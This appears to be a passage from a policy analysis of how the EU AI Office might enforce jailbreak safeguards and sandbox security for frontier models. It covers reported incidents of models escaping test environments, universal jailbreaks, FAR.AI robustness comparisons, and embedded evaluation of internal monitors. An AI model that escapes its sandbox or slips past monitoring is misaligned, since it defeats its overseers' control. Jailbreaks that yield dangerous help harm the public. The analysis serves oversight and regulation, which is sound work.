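According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the Act's research exemption by arguing that the incidents amounted to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far, but *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen called the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue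 agents.

These cases concern models that got out of their test environments. The public accounts of the Commission's requests don't mention jailbreaks, but some of the questions are relevant to them. A company that explains how it monitors its users has to explain how it would notice someone getting round its filters, and its answers about outside evaluators should show whether anyone independent has attacked those filters. The full text of the requests isn't public, so the Commission may also have asked about jailbreaks directly.

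It makes sense that the Office started with the break-ins, because they had identifiable victims and the companies had admitted them. A case about weak refusals would have to rest on possible harm. But starting with the break-ins also means that the first formal decision, if one comes, may clarify what the Act requires of a sandbox while leaving "sufficiently robust" as vague as before.

In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders, together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Russell. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they asked the Commission to follow its requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing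 power and test results.

### What a Framework can promise, and who can check it

A company sets out its commitments on jailbreaks in its Safety and Security Framework. METR's example framework shows what the Code requires and how much it leaves unspecified. METR wrote it from the perspective of a fictional developer and marked which passages come from the Code, which come from a California law on frontier AI, and which METR added. METR warns that it doesn't consider the example state of the art or believe that it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

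The example includes a tier for cyber offence. A model reaches it if it can carry out damaging attacks on its own at no greater cost than human experts would charge. To make this measurable, METR sets the threshold at a 50% success rate, with full elicitation, on hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The company must meet RAND's SL3 security goal before developing such a model. Before releasing it, the company must also verify the identity of customers who want the advanced cyber capabilities.

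An outsider with a suitable set of challenges could check whether a model had reached that tier, but would find it much harder to check whether the safeguards were good enough for it. Identity checks limit who officially gets the capability, but the promise to verify customers doesn't specify how many jailbreaks by unverified customers must fail. METR notes that the safeguards in its example may be insufficient for their tier. A signatory could adopt this text and satisfy the Code's requirement for measurable tiers without committing to any measurable level of resistance to attack.

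How far an outsider can check a promise also depends on the risk. The table takes one plausible promise for each of three risks.

| Risk | A promise a Framework might contain | What an outsider can test on the public product | What requires access from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Refusals and filters keep beginners from getting a working procedure | Whether jailbreaks produce answers to harmless stand-in questions, and at what cost | How much the model would help without safeguards |
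| Cyber offence | Only verified customers get the advanced capabilities | Whether an unverified account can get the same help through a jailbreak | How carefully the company vets customers, and what they do afterwards |
| Loss of control | The company tests the model before giving it new tools or letting it run important internal operations | Very little | Internal models, monitoring systems and records of incidents |

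FAR.AI's comparison shows how useful the third column can be. All four companies had promised "sufficiently robust" safeguards, but only two of their models resisted jailbreaking, so customers could not tell from the promise alone which models were harder to break.

For loss of control, that kind of test is nearly useless, because the models that matter most may never reach the public. The AI Office is therefore looking at "embedded evaluation", which the European Commission defines in its call for participants as giving qualified independent evaluators employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. An embedded evaluator could read an internal monitor's log and check whether the monitor had missed anything, instead of relying on the company's description.

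The Office plans to discuss the idea with experts at an online workshop in January 2027. The questions for discussion include how long evaluators should stay, who should assess their qualifications, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings. One suggestion is for reports to state what the company removed and whether the omissions affect the conclusions, which would improve on the summaries signatories publish now.

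Such work could make the Code stricter without a revision to its text. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods, so if embedded evaluation becomes established as the best way to test for loss of control, signatories will find it harder to justify not using it.

### Could the Commission prove that a safeguard was too weak?

The Code isn't law, so to fine a company over its safeguards, the Commission would have to prove that the company breached the AI Act intentionally or negligently. The Code's phrase "sufficiently robust" would help to explain what the duty to mitigate systemic risk in Article 55 requires.

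The company could reasonably argue that a successful jailbreak proves little, because AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. If one jailbreak were enough for a breach, every developer would be in breach, and the word "sufficiently" would have no meaning. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, similarly requires "appropriate" security. After hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that the theft did not by itself prove that the agency's security was inappropriate.

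The company could also argue that it had met its own criteria, which the Code allows it to set. The Commission would look inconsistent if it called those criteria negligent after the AI Office had read them in a Framework a year earlier and raised no objection. A company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros would also argue in court that nobody could have known in advance what the limit was.

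Regulators, however, routinely enforce open standards. The Bulgarian ruling also helps them, because the Court held that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate when people sued it for damages. In proceedings over a fine, the Commission would bear the burden of proof, but it would have to show only that a careful developer would have done better, not that the company could have stopped every attack. It could show this in several ways.

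The Commission could, for example, show that a company's rivals had already blocked a jailbreak that still worked on the company's model. FAR.AI's test results come close to this kind of evidence. The company might reply that its model was less capable and needed less protection, so the Commission would also have to establish the model's capabilities.

Another approach is to hold the company to its own figures. Larkspur wrote in its Model Report that 5% of jailbreak attempts might succeed, and it called the risk acceptable on that basis. If the Commission's experts tried the same kinds of attack and succeeded 40% of the time, Larkspur's justification would fail by its own reasoning. However, this approach puts companies that give precise figures at a disadvantage. A company that had written only that its filter was "highly effective" would have given the Commission nothing to refute, so the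 Office has good reason to insist on numbers in Model Reports.

A procedural breach would be the easiest to prove. A developer has no evidence that its safeguards are adequate if it published a model's weights without testing whether fine-tuning removed the refusals, or if it learned of a universal jailbreak and did not reassess the risk for two months. In both cases, the Commission could rely on documents and dates without having to persuade a court that a particular attack success rate was too high. Article 55 explicitly requires adversarial testing, so a missing test could be a breach in itself.

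The Commission could probably win a case against a company that ignored a known weakness, skipped an obvious test or misreported its results. It would have much more trouble with a company that tested diligently and reported honestly but set its safety standards too low. The second company may be more dangerous, because its model could be just as easy to misuse while its documentation would be in order.

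The power to require mitigations is more promising than a fine against such a company. To use it under Article 93, the Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, but it doesn't have to prove negligence. If its experts broke Larkspur's filter in an afternoon and the answers would have helped someone make a pathogen, that would probably be enough to demand a better filter. Larkspur would likely agree to one before the Commission had to issue a formal decision. The model would then be safer, but other developers would still not know how strong their own safeguards have to be unless the Commission published what it had asked for and why.
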